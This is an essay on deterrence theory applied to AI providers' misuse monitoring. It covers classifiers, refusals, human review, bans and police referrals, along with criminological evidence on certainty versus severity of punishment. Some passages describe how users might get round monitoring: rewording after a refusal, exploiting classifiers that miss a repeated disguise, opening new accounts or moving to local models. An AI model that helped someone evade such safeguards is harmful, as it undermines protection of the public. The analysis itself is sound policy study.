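# Certainty versus severity of punishment: what deterrence theory says about monitoring AI misuse

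## What are certainty and severity, and what does AI misuse monitoring do?

Deterrence theory is the part of criminology that studies how the threat of punishment keeps people from committing crimes. It assumes that people weigh what they would gain from an offence against the punishment they might face, and hold back if the expected punishment seems to outweigh the gain. Three properties of the punishment affect that decision: certainty, the probability that the authorities catch the offender; severity, how harsh the punishment is; and celerity, how soon it follows the act. Criminologists generally hold that certainty accounts for most of the deterrent effect. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a research summary from the US National Institute of Justice, rates the chance of getting caught as a far stronger deterrent than even draconian punishment.

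Companies that sell access to AI models also have to decide how to deter misuse. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, watch for misuse, close accounts and sometimes report users to the police. If certainty deters AI misuse more than severity does, these companies should focus more on catching misusers than on making the consequences harsher. But a theory about burglars and thieves may not describe the people who could do the most damage. Those who want a weapon capable of killing thousands may be acting on a conviction they would die for, or on a government's orders. Monitoring can also protect the public without deterring anyone, because a provider that notices a plot may be able to interrupt it.

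### Certainty, severity and celerity

Cesare Beccaria gave the classic argument for certainty in *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764). He wrote that a small punishment offenders expect to suffer makes a stronger impression than a terrible one they hope to escape, because that hope drives out fear, especially when they have seen others go unpunished. Since he held that deterrence was the only purpose of punishment, he concluded that a state should have vigilant magistrates and mild laws.

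Beccaria held that a penalty need only exceed what the offender hopes to gain, and that anything more is superfluous. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham was more concerned with the minimum. In *Of the Proportion Between Punishments and Offences*, a chapter of his main work on morals and legislation, he argued that a punishment is wasted if it does not outweigh the profit of the offence, by which he meant any satisfaction the offender expects, not only money. He added that the punishment must grow as its certainty shrinks. Taken literally, this means that a penalty imposed on half of all offenders must be twice as heavy as one imposed on every offender. Bentham thus let severity make up for missing certainty, a trade-off that economists later put into a formal model. Beccaria, by contrast, expected the hope of escape to cancel out the extra severity.

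Beccaria argued that celerity, or the speed of punishment, matters because the shorter the interval between crime and punishment, the more firmly people connect the two, until the punishment seems a necessary effect of the crime. Bentham proposed making up for delay with a heavier penalty, since the profit of an offence usually arrives at once. Beccaria thought that most people act on immediate associations, but that those "passionately attached to a single object" also act on remote ones. This exception bears on terrorism, because a slow punishment may be about as vivid to a fanatic as a quick one.

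Deterrence depends on what the would-be offender believes. Perceived risk is that person's own estimate of the chance of getting caught, which may be far from the true chance. According to NIJ, the police deter crime when they raise this estimate, and seeing an officer with handcuffs is more likely to influence an offender than a new law with longer sentences. NIJ defines certainty to include both catching and punishing, but it also reports no evidence that deterrence grows as conviction or imprisonment becomes more likely. It is therefore clearer to use "certainty" only for the chance of getting caught, and to say "conviction" or "punishment" where a study measures those.

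### What fear does, and what works without it

General deterrence is the effect of a threatened punishment on people who have not been punished. Drivers slow down on a road they know the police patrol, and a ChatGPT user drops a question about explosives after reading that OpenAI reports people. Specific deterrence is the effect of a punishment on the later conduct of the person who received it, as when a shoplifter pays a fine and stops stealing, or a user returns from a suspension and keeps to the rules. Deterrence is often partial. In restrictive deterrence, offenders continue, but less frequently or more cautiously, to avoid getting caught. For example, a drug dealer sells only to people he knows, and a scammer who has received one warning sends fewer prohibited requests.

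Deterrence also varies in what the would-be offender fears. Deterrence by punishment relies on fear of a later penalty. A burglar passes a house by because he fears prison, and a fraudster avoids using a chatbot because he fears being reported to the police. Deterrence by denial makes success look unlikely. The burglar passes by because the door looks too strong to force, and the fraudster doesn't try because he expects the model to refuse. If the burglar tries the door and fails, the lock has stopped him without deterring him, a distinction that often comes up with AI safeguards.

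Incapacitation removes a person's ability to offend, whether or not they fear punishment. A burglar in a cell cannot break into houses, and a user who has lost every account with a provider cannot use that provider's service to plan an attack. Bentham called this disablement and distinguished it from the example that a punishment sets for others. Displacement can undo incapacitation by moving the same plan to another service, method or place. Burglars can move to the next street when a patrol arrives, and a user who loses an account can sign up with a competitor or download a model that runs on a home computer, where no provider monitors its use.

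### One conversation, step by step

Misuse monitoring is a provider's automatic and human review of AI use to find prohibited activity. Its designers seldom describe it as a deterrent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), defines misuse as a user's deliberate instruction to an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. It describes monitoring as detecting such attempts and responding so that the person cannot use any access to cause severe harm. This is denial and incapacitation, though fear among users may follow as a side effect.

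Suppose someone spends several evenings asking a chatbot about biological weapons, at first in general terms and then with questions that reveal the outline of a plan.

Software scans conversations before any person reads them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the tools: classifiers (programs that score text for signs of a violation), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with known illegal ones. The tools cover behaviour as well as content, and OpenAI notes that a message that seems harmless alone can look different as part of a pattern across a long conversation or several conversations. This step raises certainty, because no company could read everything by hand, but it raises perceived risk only if the user knows about it.

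A refusal or a block comes next, often within the same exchange. The model may decline the request because its developers trained it to. If it doesn't, a separate filter can withhold the answer. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes monitors that block a response that looks unsafe and simultaneously start an automated review. A refusal or block lowers the user's chance of success but doesn't change severity, since the user loses only an answer. It is also the quickest consequence in the chain, and a blocked reply may lead the user to guess that somebody is watching.

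A person then reviews the flagged material. At OpenAI, trained reviewers read it alongside the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, then dismiss the case, treat it as a violation or pass it on for closer examination. Certainty depends on this stage as much as on the software, because a dangerous user whose flag a reviewer dismisses has effectively not been caught. Review also protects novelists, students and frightened people from punishment they don't deserve.

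If the reviewers find a violation, the mildest response is a warning. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists warning, suspension and termination of access as its three grades of enforcement. OpenAI has a similar scale for one kind of abuse, requests for sexual material involving children. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*, ChatGPT ends the conversation and displays a warning, OpenAI may suspend the account temporarily, and repeated violations can lead to permanent closure after a separate review. A warning has almost no severity, but it raises perceived risk by showing users who thought nobody was looking that they were wrong. A determined user may respond by becoming more careful, which is restrictive deterrence and has little benefit.

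A ban, which closes the account, is the heaviest penalty a provider can impose by itself. OpenAI says that it may also close the user's other accounts and take steps to stop new ones. A ban adds only a little severity. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, people banned for breaking its usage policy can still log in to export their data. A ban also incapacitates the user on that one service, which makes the user's plan less likely to succeed to the extent that the plan needed the service. Bans are common. Anthropic counted 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, but its reasons for banning include signing up from an unsupported country, so the figure is a poor measure of how many dangerous people were banned.

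Providers can also share what they know. In 2026 a lead from WhatsApp prompted OpenAI to investigate a scam operation in Cambodia and ban its network of ChatGPT accounts, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* adds that OpenAI blocked new registrations and gave its findings to the authorities. Such sharing raises certainty on the service that receives the tip. It also works against displacement, since the next provider may already be alert when offenders move there.

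A referral is a report that a provider makes to the police or another authority on its own initiative. It can raise the severity of punishment from a lost account to a criminal record, and the police may stop a plot even if the threat of punishment did not deter the plotter. OpenAI investigates cases with signs of serious harm more deeply and notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible" risk to others. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no breakdown of that total.

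Reviewers do not refer every user they ban to the police. Eight months before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI had identified the shooter's account, according to a lawsuit by the province that Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* describes. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’* reports that the company banned the account but did not tell the police, because it judged that the conversations fell below its threshold for doing so. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologising for not telling them. Certainty in the strict sense was 100 percent, since the provider caught the user and imposed its penalty, but the attack still went ahead.

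Prosecution is the last step, and the provider does not control it. Tom's Hardware reported what happened after several referrals. A Florida woman allegedly told Claude on September 26, 2026 that she would shoot up the sheriff's office. Anthropic's reviewers alerted the police, and court records list a felony charge dated September 30. A Florida man who had spoken to ChatGPT in March about killing his former girlfriend pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation. A user who threatened Anthropic's chief executive in a Claude chat and said he had bought a rifle was neither arrested nor charged, although Anthropic had notified the police. So the severity of punishment after a referral varies widely, and the chance of punishment is lower than the chance of detection. The woman called her conversation a "diary". If she meant that she expected no one to read it, she saw almost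 no risk of being caught, and even a severe penalty could not have deterred her.

In *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview for the research organisation GovAI, Clifford notes that monitoring also reveals new weaknesses and patterns of misuse, which developers can use to improve their other safeguards. These improvements make the next attacker less likely to succeed, even if the current one gets away.

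### Three kinds of user

How much these steps achieve depends on the type of user. The curious or impulsive user asks out of interest, anger or bravado and has no settled plan. The committed actor is a person or group willing to suffer heavy personal loss, even death, for a cause. The state-backed actor is a person or team that a government funds, directs or protects.

For curious users, a ban is a nuisance that perhaps means losing a tool for work or school, and a fairly high chance of it may be enough to deter them. Someone who expects to die in an attack will hardly care about losing a chatbot account. A state-backed operator's employer can replace a lost account, and the operator need not fear arrest by police who answer to the same government. Bentham warned that a punishment "the same in name" does not cause the same pain in two different people. He also mocked the Anglo-Saxon laws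 that set a fixed price on every life, 200 shillings for a peasant and 7,200 for a king, because an heir who wanted his inheritance sooner could kill his father and pay the fine. He argued that a law fails in this way wherever it caps the punishment but the profit from the offence has no limit.

The severity of a ban is limited. A provider that raises its detection rate from 45 to 90 percent of misusers doubles the expected punishment, but this makes little difference to a committed or state-backed actor, who loses almost nothing from a ban. Bentham's remedy was a heavier penalty, which the provider cannot impose, and a person ready to die already disregards most of what a court could add. Bentham nevertheless insisted that all men calculate, even madmen, though he was most confident of this when the motive was money. A person who gives no weight to punishment may still calculate the odds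 that the plan will fail.

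## Why would the chance of being caught matter more than the punishment?

Bentham pictured an offender who weighs the profit of a crime against the pain of its punishment. Nearly two centuries later the economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, turned that picture into an equation. He assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from the best other use of their time and resources. Criminals, in his account, have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs. What an offender can expect is

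EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

EU stands for expected utility, and U for how much the person values an outcome. Y is the income from the offence, in both money and satisfaction, and f is the punishment converted into money. The offender ends up with Y minus f with probability p, and otherwise keeps all of Y. Becker's p is the probability of conviction, which is lower than the probability of getting caught because some people the police catch never reach a court.

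### Becker's answer: offenders like risk

Raising either the chance of being caught (p) or the punishment (f) makes the offence less attractive. To find out which matters more, we have to compare the effects of raising each by the same percentage. Polinsky and Shavell (1999) point out in *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence* that any other comparison depends on the choice of units, since an extra hour in prison is trivial and an extra year is not.

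If p rises by one percent, the bad outcome becomes slightly more likely, and expected utility falls by one percent of p[U(Y) − U(Y − f)]. If f rises by one percent, the bad outcome stays as likely as before but becomes slightly worse. Expected utility then falls by about one percent of p × f × U′(Y − f), where U′(Y − f) is the value of one more unit of money to someone who has just paid the penalty. Dividing both by p and f shows that certainty deters more if

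[U(Y) − U(Y − f)] / f > U′(Y − f)

The left side is the average value of a unit of money between the punished and unpunished outcomes, and the right side is its value at the punished outcome. The left side can be larger only if each extra unit is worth more to people when they have more money. Economists call such people risk-seeking, because they prefer a gamble to a sure sum equal to its average payout. For risk-averse people, an extra unit is worth most when they have least, so severity deters more than certainty. For risk-neutral people, who care only about the average payout, the two sides are equal.

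Suppose an offence brings in 100 and the punishment takes away 50. Raising the chance of being caught by a given percentage deters more than raising the punishment by the same percentage if the average utility lost per unit of punishment is greater than the marginal utility of money at 50, the amount the offender keeps if caught. For a risk-seeking offender, who values money by its square, the average is (10,000 − 2,500)/50 = 150 and the marginal utility is 100, so raising the chance of being caught deters more. For a risk-averse offender, who values money by its square root, the figures are about 0.059 and 0.071, so raising the punishment deters more.

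The economist Gordon Tullock doubted that the question mattered. *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects*, a critique of the usual ranking of certainty above severity, quotes him asking why a criminal should care whether he faces a 1-in-100 chance of one year in prison or a 1-in-1,000 chance of ten years. A risk-neutral criminal wouldn't care, but a risk-seeking one would prefer the 1-in-1,000 chance because he is more likely to go free, so the rare, harsh punishment deters him less.

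Becker accepted the common view among judges that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, and inferred that offenders must be risk-seeking, at least over the range of punishments they face. If offenders were risk-neutral, Becker argued, the cheapest policy would be to convict very few of them and punish those extremely harshly, since police and courts cost money. AI companies can't replace certainty with severity in this way on their own, because the heaviest punishment they can impose is a ban.

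The inference that criminals prefer risk has bothered other economists, since most people avoid risk when money is at stake and there is no obvious reason for criminals to be different. Mungan and Klick (2016), in *Identifying Criminals' Risk Preferences*, list several other reasons why offenders might respond more to certainty, including discounting, stigma and the loss of illegal gains. Each reason depends on facts about the punishment that differ between a ban and a prison sentence.

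### Discounting, shame and misjudged odds

People usually give less weight to a punishment the further away it is, so the later years of a long sentence add little to its deterrent effect. A 50 percent chance of two years in prison and a 10 percent chance of ten years both have an expected length of one year. But suppose a person gives each year in prison only 0.8 times the weight of the year before. Two years then weigh 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, and half of that is 0.90. Ten years weigh 4.46, and a tenth of that is 0.45. The likelier, shorter sentence therefore weighs twice as much. Even an endless sentence would weigh only 5 at this rate, so a 10 percent chance of it would weigh 0.50, still far below 0.90.

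Polinsky and Shavell use the same discount rate to compare lengthening a sentence with raising the chance of punishment. They start from a 50 percent chance of a ten-year sentence. Lengthening the sentence by a fifth, to twelve years, raises the discounted expected sentence by only about 4 percent. Raising the probability by a fifth, to 60 percent, raises it by 20 percent. They add that many criminologists believe criminals focus more on the present than other people do, which would make the gap larger.

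The argument from discounting works well for prison, but it has little to do with bans, because a banned user loses the account at once. Discounting matters for AI misuse only after a referral, when a prosecution may lead to a long sentence. The most dangerous users may also discount the future less. Someone who spends two years preparing an attack can evidently wait for a distant reward, so if he fears punishment at all, he might take a distant punishment seriously too.

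Being caught also harms offenders before any court passes sentence. The criminologist Nagin notes in his review *Deterrence* that an arrest can bring censure from friends and family and a loss of social and economic standing, whatever the sentence. This informal harm may be far greater than that of the formal punishment. It depends mostly on whether the police catch the offender, so it adds to the effect of certainty and hardly changes with severity. Polinsky and Shavell give a numerical example in which the first year of prison does the offender 200 units of harm, because of the stigma and the shock, and every later year does 10. With a 50 percent chance of ten years in prison, the expected harm is 145. Adding two years to the sentence raises it to 155, while increasing the chance to 60 percent raises it to 174.

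A ban probably has few consequences of this kind. An arrest often becomes public, but usually only the user sees the notice of a ban. A student banned for asking about nerve agents does not have to tell his parents or his university. The informal consequences could become large if the provider refers him to the police and officers come to his door. Evidence from criminology that the fear of arrest deters people therefore supports referrals more than it supports bans.

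Another possible explanation is that people misjudge probabilities. *Economics of Criminal Behavior* (Eide, 1997), a survey of the field, makes explicit that the p in Becker's equation is the offender's own estimate. Eide notes that people in many laboratory experiments, including one that offered burglaries among the choices, did not follow the rules of expected utility. Economists have therefore tried models in which people overweight or underweight probabilities.

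Suppose a burglar treats any risk below 5 percent as no risk at all. If his chance of getting caught is 3 percent, doubling the sentence has no effect on him, but doubling the chance to 6 percent makes him take the whole sentence into account. This is close to Beccaria's view that the hope of escape drives out fear. But people can also give a tiny chance too much weight, as lottery players do, and somebody who did the same with a tiny chance of life in prison would respond strongly to severity. Misjudging risk makes certainty matter more than severity only if would-be offenders tend to round small risks down.

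### Penalties that are too small, and people no penalty can reach

These arguments all compare a small increase in certainty with a small increase in severity, when the punishment already hurts. In *Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package*, Mendes and McDonald object to the conclusion that severity hardly matters. In their reading of deterrence theory, would-be offenders multiply the probabilities of arrest and conviction by the length of the sentence. If the police arrest 40 percent of offenders, the courts convict half of those, and the average sentence is ten years, an offender can expect 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 2 years in prison. If any of the three numbers is zero, so is the expected punishment. They quote Ernest van den Haag, who wrote in 1975 that "neither certainty nor severity of punishment can substitute for the other".

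Nagin ranks certainty first, but he agrees that being caught must lead to a consequence unpleasant enough to deter, even if it isn't draconian. He also thinks that longer sentences have diminishing returns, so adding time to a short sentence deters more than adding the same time to a long one. If the same holds for AI misuse, extra severity would deter most where penalties are light, as when a provider can only close accounts.

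*Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects* also quotes Van den Haag's explanation for why Beccaria and Bentham stressed certainty so much. Eighteenth-century penalties were extremely severe, but the authorities applied them haphazardly, so the reformers emphasized the certainty that was missing. AI providers are in nearly the opposite position, with software that scans conversations on a large scale but only light penalties. Beccaria's advice would be of little use to them if they took it to mean that severity doesn't matter.

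Increasing a penalty also has no effect on people who already can't pay it in full. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, called people and firms "judgment proof" if they cause accidents and can't pay the full amount they owe. An uninsured driver who owns $10,000 loses the same $10,000 whether the court awards his victim $50,000 or $5 million, so the larger award gives him no further reason to drive carefully.

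Shavell wrote about accidents and money, but the idea also applies to crime and to other punishments. Many committed and state-backed actors are judgment-proof in this wider sense.

Mungan and Klick count judgment-proofness among the reasons certainty can outweigh severity. Once a fine takes everything a person has, raising it further has no effect, but raising the chance of having to pay it still does. Even if the driver is certain to pay, though, he loses only $10,000, so if breaking the law is worth more to him than that, no amount of policing can deter him through punishment. Mungan and Klick also mention models in which some criminals can't be deterred, and suggest thinking of them as people who gain an extremely large benefit from the crime. A would-be mass murderer may both have very little to lose and place an enormous value on success.

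Lawyers and economists have often confused this problem with a low chance of getting caught. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating the judgment-proof defendant, who can't pay, from the "disappearing" one, who might be able to pay but isn't caught. A fraudster who hides behind false names is a disappearing defendant, so better detection makes him easier to punish. Better detection can make a suicidal attacker's plan fail, even though it doesn't make him easier to punish.

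### A simple model of AI misuse

In Becker's equation, offenders keep what they gained even if a court convicts them. Mungan and Klick (2014), in *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts, and Implied Risk Preferences*, drop this assumption. Let b be the gain from the crime, s the penalty, and a the share of the gain that the offender loses if he is caught. A risk-neutral offender then expects

b − pab − ps

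One percent more certainty lowers the offender's expected payoff by one percent of p(ab + s), while one percent more severity lowers it by one percent of ps. Certainty therefore matters more whenever an offender who is caught loses any of the gain, even if he has no preference for risk. In the extreme case, where a thief who is caught always has to give back everything, a higher p makes him both more likely to be punished and less likely to profit.

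Mungan and Klick find that, for failed crimes, the prospect of punishment doesn't by itself give certainty an advantage over severity. A higher chance of detection must also come with a higher chance of failure, as when more guards at a bank both catch more robbers and stop more robberies. Misuse monitoring can meet this condition if the provider detects the user before he gets the help he wants. If reviewers find the conversation a month after he got his answer, the provider can still punish him, but it is too late to withhold the help.

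A small model shows how much these differences matter. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and it assumes that the person is risk-neutral. Someone is considering whether to use an AI service for a harmful plan. Success is worth b to this person. The provider detects the plan with probability p, and detection ends it and costs the person s. The attempt costs c in time and money whatever happens. The best alternative, such as another AI model, a library or giving up, is worth v. The person uses the service only if

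(1 − p)b − ps − c > v

Solving for p gives the lowest detection rate that keeps this person off the service:

p = (b − c − v) / (b + s)

Let b = 100, c = 5 and v = 0, so that the person has no worthwhile alternative. If the only penalty is a ban, with s = 1, the provider needs a detection rate of 95/101, or 94 percent. If detection leads to prison, with s = 200, the required rate falls to 95/300, or 32 percent. Severity matters far more here than the usual ranking would suggest, but it takes a large change to have this effect. Doubling the severity of the ban from 1 to 2 lowers the required rate by only about one percentage point.

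Raising p lowers the expected value of the plan in two ways. Each percentage point of detection takes away 1 through denial, because the plan becomes less likely to succeed. It takes away another 0.01 through punishment if the penalty is a ban, or 2 if the penalty is prison, so with a ban almost all the deterrence comes from the prospect of failure. Doubling the detection rate from 45 to 90 percent then adds only 0.45 to the expected penalty but cuts the value of using the service from about 50 to about 4.

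Now suppose the person has a decent alternative, worth v = 60. With a ban as the only penalty, the required rate falls to 35/101, or 35 percent. At that rate the person leaves the service but continues the plan by a method worth 60 to them instead of 95, the value of using the service if nobody were watching. The public gains something if the alternative is slower or more likely to fail. A provider that counted only the misuse on its own service would wrongly count this as a complete success.

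Even the 35 percent figure holds only if detection ends the plan everywhere, which a ban alone doesn't do. If the person can still turn to the alternative after losing the account, trying the AI service first is much less risky, and the provider needs a detection rate of about 85 percent to make him skip it. A referral that leads to an arrest, or a warning to other providers, comes closer to ending the plan everywhere.

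The denial effect disappears if a banned user can open a new account and continue. In the notation of Mungan and Klick, a is then zero, and the person expects b − ps − c. With s = 1, this is still 94 even if the provider is certain to detect him, so no detection rate can deter him. With s = 200, a detection rate of 47.5 percent is enough, but only because of the threat of prison. If detection disrupts only part of the plan, and a ban is the only penalty and he has no alternative, it must destroy at least 94 percent of the plan's value before any detection rate can deter him. Whether banned users can resume is therefore at least as important as how many of them the provider catches.

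Committed actors probably value success much more. If b is 10,000 and the other values match the first example, the required rate is above 99.9 percent with a ban and still 98 percent with the prison sentence that was so effective before. The provider would have to convince this person that failure is almost certain.

In all these examples, p is the chance of detection over the whole project. The chance that the provider flags a single message or conversation can be much lower. If a plan takes 30 conversations and each has an independent 9 percent chance of leading to detection, the chance over the whole project is about 94 percent. Reaching the 32 percent that is enough to deter when the punishment is prison takes only 1.3 percent per conversation. Long projects are therefore harder to hide than single questions. But the conversations are unlikely to be independent. A classifier that misses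 a disguised request will probably miss the same disguise again, and a user who notices a refusal can change the wording or move part of the work elsewhere. Treating the conversations as independent would therefore overstate the provider's chance of catching a careful user.

Perceived risk may differ from this true chance. Someone who thinks p is 5 percent when it is really 94 percent will go ahead, and the provider will most likely catch him. Someone who makes the opposite mistake will stay away, even though the provider probably would not have caught him.

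## What do studies of crime find about certainty and severity?

Either certainty or severity can look decisive in a model with invented numbers. To find out which matters more in practice, researchers need cases where only one of them changed, and these are rare. Cities with a lot of crime hire more police, so a simple comparison of cities can make it look as if police cause crime. *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2004) cites a survey of 22 papers, 18 of which found either no relationship or more crime where there were more police. The more convincing studies use events that changed policing or penalties for reasons unrelated to the crime rate.

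### Police on the street

Di Tella and Schargrodsky found such an event in Buenos Aires. On July 18, 1994, a bomb destroyed the city's main Jewish centre and killed 85 people. A week later the government posted police around the clock at more than 270 Jewish and Muslim institutions. The officers were there because of terrorism, but thieves also stole cars on those streets. The economists counted car thefts from April to December 1994 on 876 blocks in three neighbourhoods. Thirty-seven of those blocks contained a guarded building. Thefts on the guarded blocks fell by 75 percent compared with blocks further away, but there was no effect even one block away. They interpret the drop as deterrence, because arrests of car thieves would have reduced thefts on every block, not only the guarded ones. They acknowledge that some thefts may have moved elsewhere.

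Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013) reanalysed the data in a paper also titled *Do Police Reduce Crime?* and came to doubt the result. Guard duty took more than a third of the roughly 200 officers at one police station. The government brought in replacements, but there are no data on how many officers patrolled the other streets. It also banned parking outside the guarded buildings, so there may have been fewer cars there to steal. To look for displacement, they separated the unguarded blocks within three blocks of a guarded building from those further away. They then compared only blocks in the same neighbourhood that had the same record of thefts before the attack. Thefts rose on the nearby blocks by about 0.06 per block per month, and the guarded blocks did no better than the distant ones.

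This test could easily have missed a 75 percent fall in thefts. It includes only 21 guarded blocks, which had averaged about 0.03 thefts a month before the attack, so a fall of that size would be about 0.02 thefts, less than the margin of error of about 0.03. Donohue and colleagues themselves say that the data do not allow firm conclusions. The Buenos Aires study is therefore weaker evidence for deterrence than the 75 percent figure suggests.

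Trials of policing at hot spots, which are small areas with a lot of crime, are more reliable because researchers randomly choose which hot spots get more police. In Minneapolis, 3 percent of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. In the first of these trials, Sherman and Weisburd roughly doubled patrols at some hot spots and left patrols unchanged at others. Nagin reports that crime calls fell by 6 to 13 percent. He also cites Braga's review of nine evaluations, seven of which found significant reductions in crime. Braga found no evidence that much crime moved to the streets immediately around the hot spots, and in some studies crime fell there too.

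Removing police also affects crime. In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. According to an account that Nagin cites, robberies and other street crimes rose sharply, but fraud changed much less. Robbers risk being caught by a passing officer, but fraudsters seldom do, and AI misuse looks more like fraud in this respect.

Nagin distinguishes two ways police can deter crime. As sentinels, they prevent crimes by making opportunities look too risky, and as apprehension agents, they catch people who have already committed a crime. He regards the sentinel role as the main source of deterrence and finds only limited evidence that the apprehension role deters. For example, studies found that police who responded faster to emergency calls caught no more offenders, perhaps because most people call well after the crime. Better investigations probably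 don't raise the risk of arrest much either.

A filter that interrupts a dangerous conversation is similar to a sentinel, while a reviewer who reads the conversation the next day is more like a detective. We can therefore learn little from most of the evidence on policing about how much such reviews deter misuse.

### A register that makes offenders easier to identify

The best evidence on detection after the fact comes from Denmark's DNA register. In May 2005 Denmark allowed the police to register the DNA of anyone charged with an offence with a maximum sentence of at least 18 months. Before then, only suspects in the most serious cases qualified. The share of charged offenders whose DNA was registered rose from 4 percent in May to almost 40 percent in October. The reform made the police more likely to identify someone in the register who left DNA at a crime scene, but it did not raise the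 penalties for new crimes.

In *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, Anker, Doleac and Landersø compared men aged 18 to 30 whom the police charged in the two years before the reform with similar men charged in the two years after. They left out the summer of 2005, when police departments were short of staff and slow to apply the new rules. The sample contains 38,674 men and 66,911 charges. A man could hardly have chosen his date of charge with the register in mind, so the date made some men more likely than others to be registered, roughly at random.

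Within a year, about 15 percent of the men charged before the reform had committed another crime that led to a conviction. Registration lowered this share by 6.5 percentage points, or 42 percent. After three years, the share was 4.7 points lower, from a base of 37.5 percent, and the difference was only marginally significant. The number of new convictions was still about a fifth lower.

Even if a DNA register deters crime, convictions may hardly change, because registered men may commit fewer crimes while the police solve a larger share of them. Anker and colleagues separated these two effects by looking at how quickly charges were brought. A DNA sample can take up to four weeks to process, so a match is unlikely to have helped the police if they charged someone within three weeks of the crime. A fall in these fast charges must come from fewer crimes. In the first year, the chance of a conviction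 after a fast charge fell by 43 percent. The chance of one after a slower charge barely changed, as one would expect if fewer crimes and better detection cancelled each other out in those cases.

This allowed them to estimate how strongly crime responds to the chance of getting caught. Without registration, the average man would have committed about 1.63 crimes over three years, including those the police never solved. Registration prevented about 0.52 of these, a fall of 32 percent. It also led the police to solve an extra 0.077 crimes per man, which raised the detection rate from about 40 percent to about 45 percent, an increase of roughly 12 percent. The ratio of the two changes is the elasticity of crime with respect to detection:

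−32% / 12% ≈ −2.7

In other words, one percent more certainty goes with 2.7 percent less crime. One assumption behind the estimate is that registration deters crimes the police solve quickly as strongly as crimes they solve slowly. If the two effects differ by 20 percent, the elasticity lies between −2.4 and −2.9. The estimate could also be misleading if the registered men misjudged how often DNA catches criminals. They knew about the register because they had given samples, but television dramas may have led them to think it catches more criminals than it does. Crime would then be responding to a rise in perceived risk larger than the 12 percent rise in actual risk.

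A provider's logs are more like the DNA register than a patrol, because they help to identify someone after the act without physically preventing it or making the penalty worse. But logs are easier to evade, since a banned user can open an account under another name. People cannot change their DNA, and Anker and colleagues point out that it is extremely difficult to avoid leaving any at a crime scene because people shed skin cells all the time. The register is therefore better evidence about services that verify who their users are than about services where a new email address is enough to open an account.

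Everyone in the Danish study had also already faced a criminal charge, and those in the register knew that the police had their DNA. The closest equivalent to a registered man is a user who has been warned and knows that the provider is now paying attention. The study is much weaker evidence about users who have never had contact with the provider's reviewers. A DNA match in Denmark could also lead to prison, so the same increase in detection would presumably deter less if the only consequence were a lost account.

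### Longer sentences

California's three-strikes law is the best-known test of severity. A person with one "strike", meaning a serious or violent felony on their record, receives double the usual sentence for the next felony. For those with two strikes, the law set a minimum of 25 years. Trial outcomes depend partly on luck, so Helland and Tabarrok (2007), in *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, compared people with two strikes to people with one who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offence. The groups were alike in age, race and time spent in prison, but only those with two strikes faced the third-strike penalty, and they were about 20 percent less likely to be arrested again. Helland and Tabarrok made the same comparison in states without such laws to check that the difference came from the penalty and not from the kind of people who end up with two strikes.

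Severity did deter here, but it took a very large increase. If a third felony would otherwise have brought ten years, which is a generous assumption for many felonies, 25 years is an increase of 150 percent. A 20 percent fall in arrests then implies an elasticity of about −0.13, a small fraction of the Danish figure for detection. The two figures cover different countries and offenders, so the comparison is rough. Nagin notes that, by Helland and Tabarrok's own calculation, the cost of such long imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit of preventing those crimes.

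In *I'd rather be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, the economist Radha Iyengar found similar declines in California, of 20 percent among people eligible for a second strike and 28 percent among those eligible for a third. She also found two unintended consequences. Because almost any third felony now brought a very long sentence, offenders had less reason to choose a milder crime, and those who continued were more likely to commit violent ones. Some offenders also moved their crimes to neighbouring states with milder laws. Both problems could arise with AI. If a provider bans people for every violation, a user who has already broken a minor rule has nothing more to lose by asking for something worse. If one provider is much harsher than others, some of its users will leave for a competitor.

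Other increases in severity have had no visible effect. In Richmond, Virginia, Project Exile moved gun cases against people with felony records to the federal courts, which imposed much longer sentences. Raphael and Ludwig compared Richmond with other cities that had similar trends in gun homicide, and adults in Richmond with juveniles, whom the programme did not cover. They found no sign that the threat of longer sentences deterred anyone.

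Another test compares offending just before and just after people turn 18. In Florida, as in many places, people move at that age from the juvenile courts to the adult courts, where punishment is more likely and much harsher. If severity deters, offending should drop suddenly at 18. In *The Deterrent Effect of Prison*, Lee and McCrary (2017) looked for such a drop in felony arrest records. They estimated that the odds of offending fell by only about 2 percent, which could easily be due to chance, and their margin of error excluded declines of 11 percent or more. The design is strong because people just over 18 hardly differ from those just under it, except in the penalties they face.

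Young men did notice the change in a survey study by Hjalmarsson that Nagin describes, which answers the possible objection that teenagers don't know about it. On reaching the age of majority, they raised their estimate of the probability of going to jail for stealing a car by an average of 5.2 percentage points. Hjalmarsson nevertheless found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes. People this young may care so little about the future that an extra year in prison hardly matters to them.

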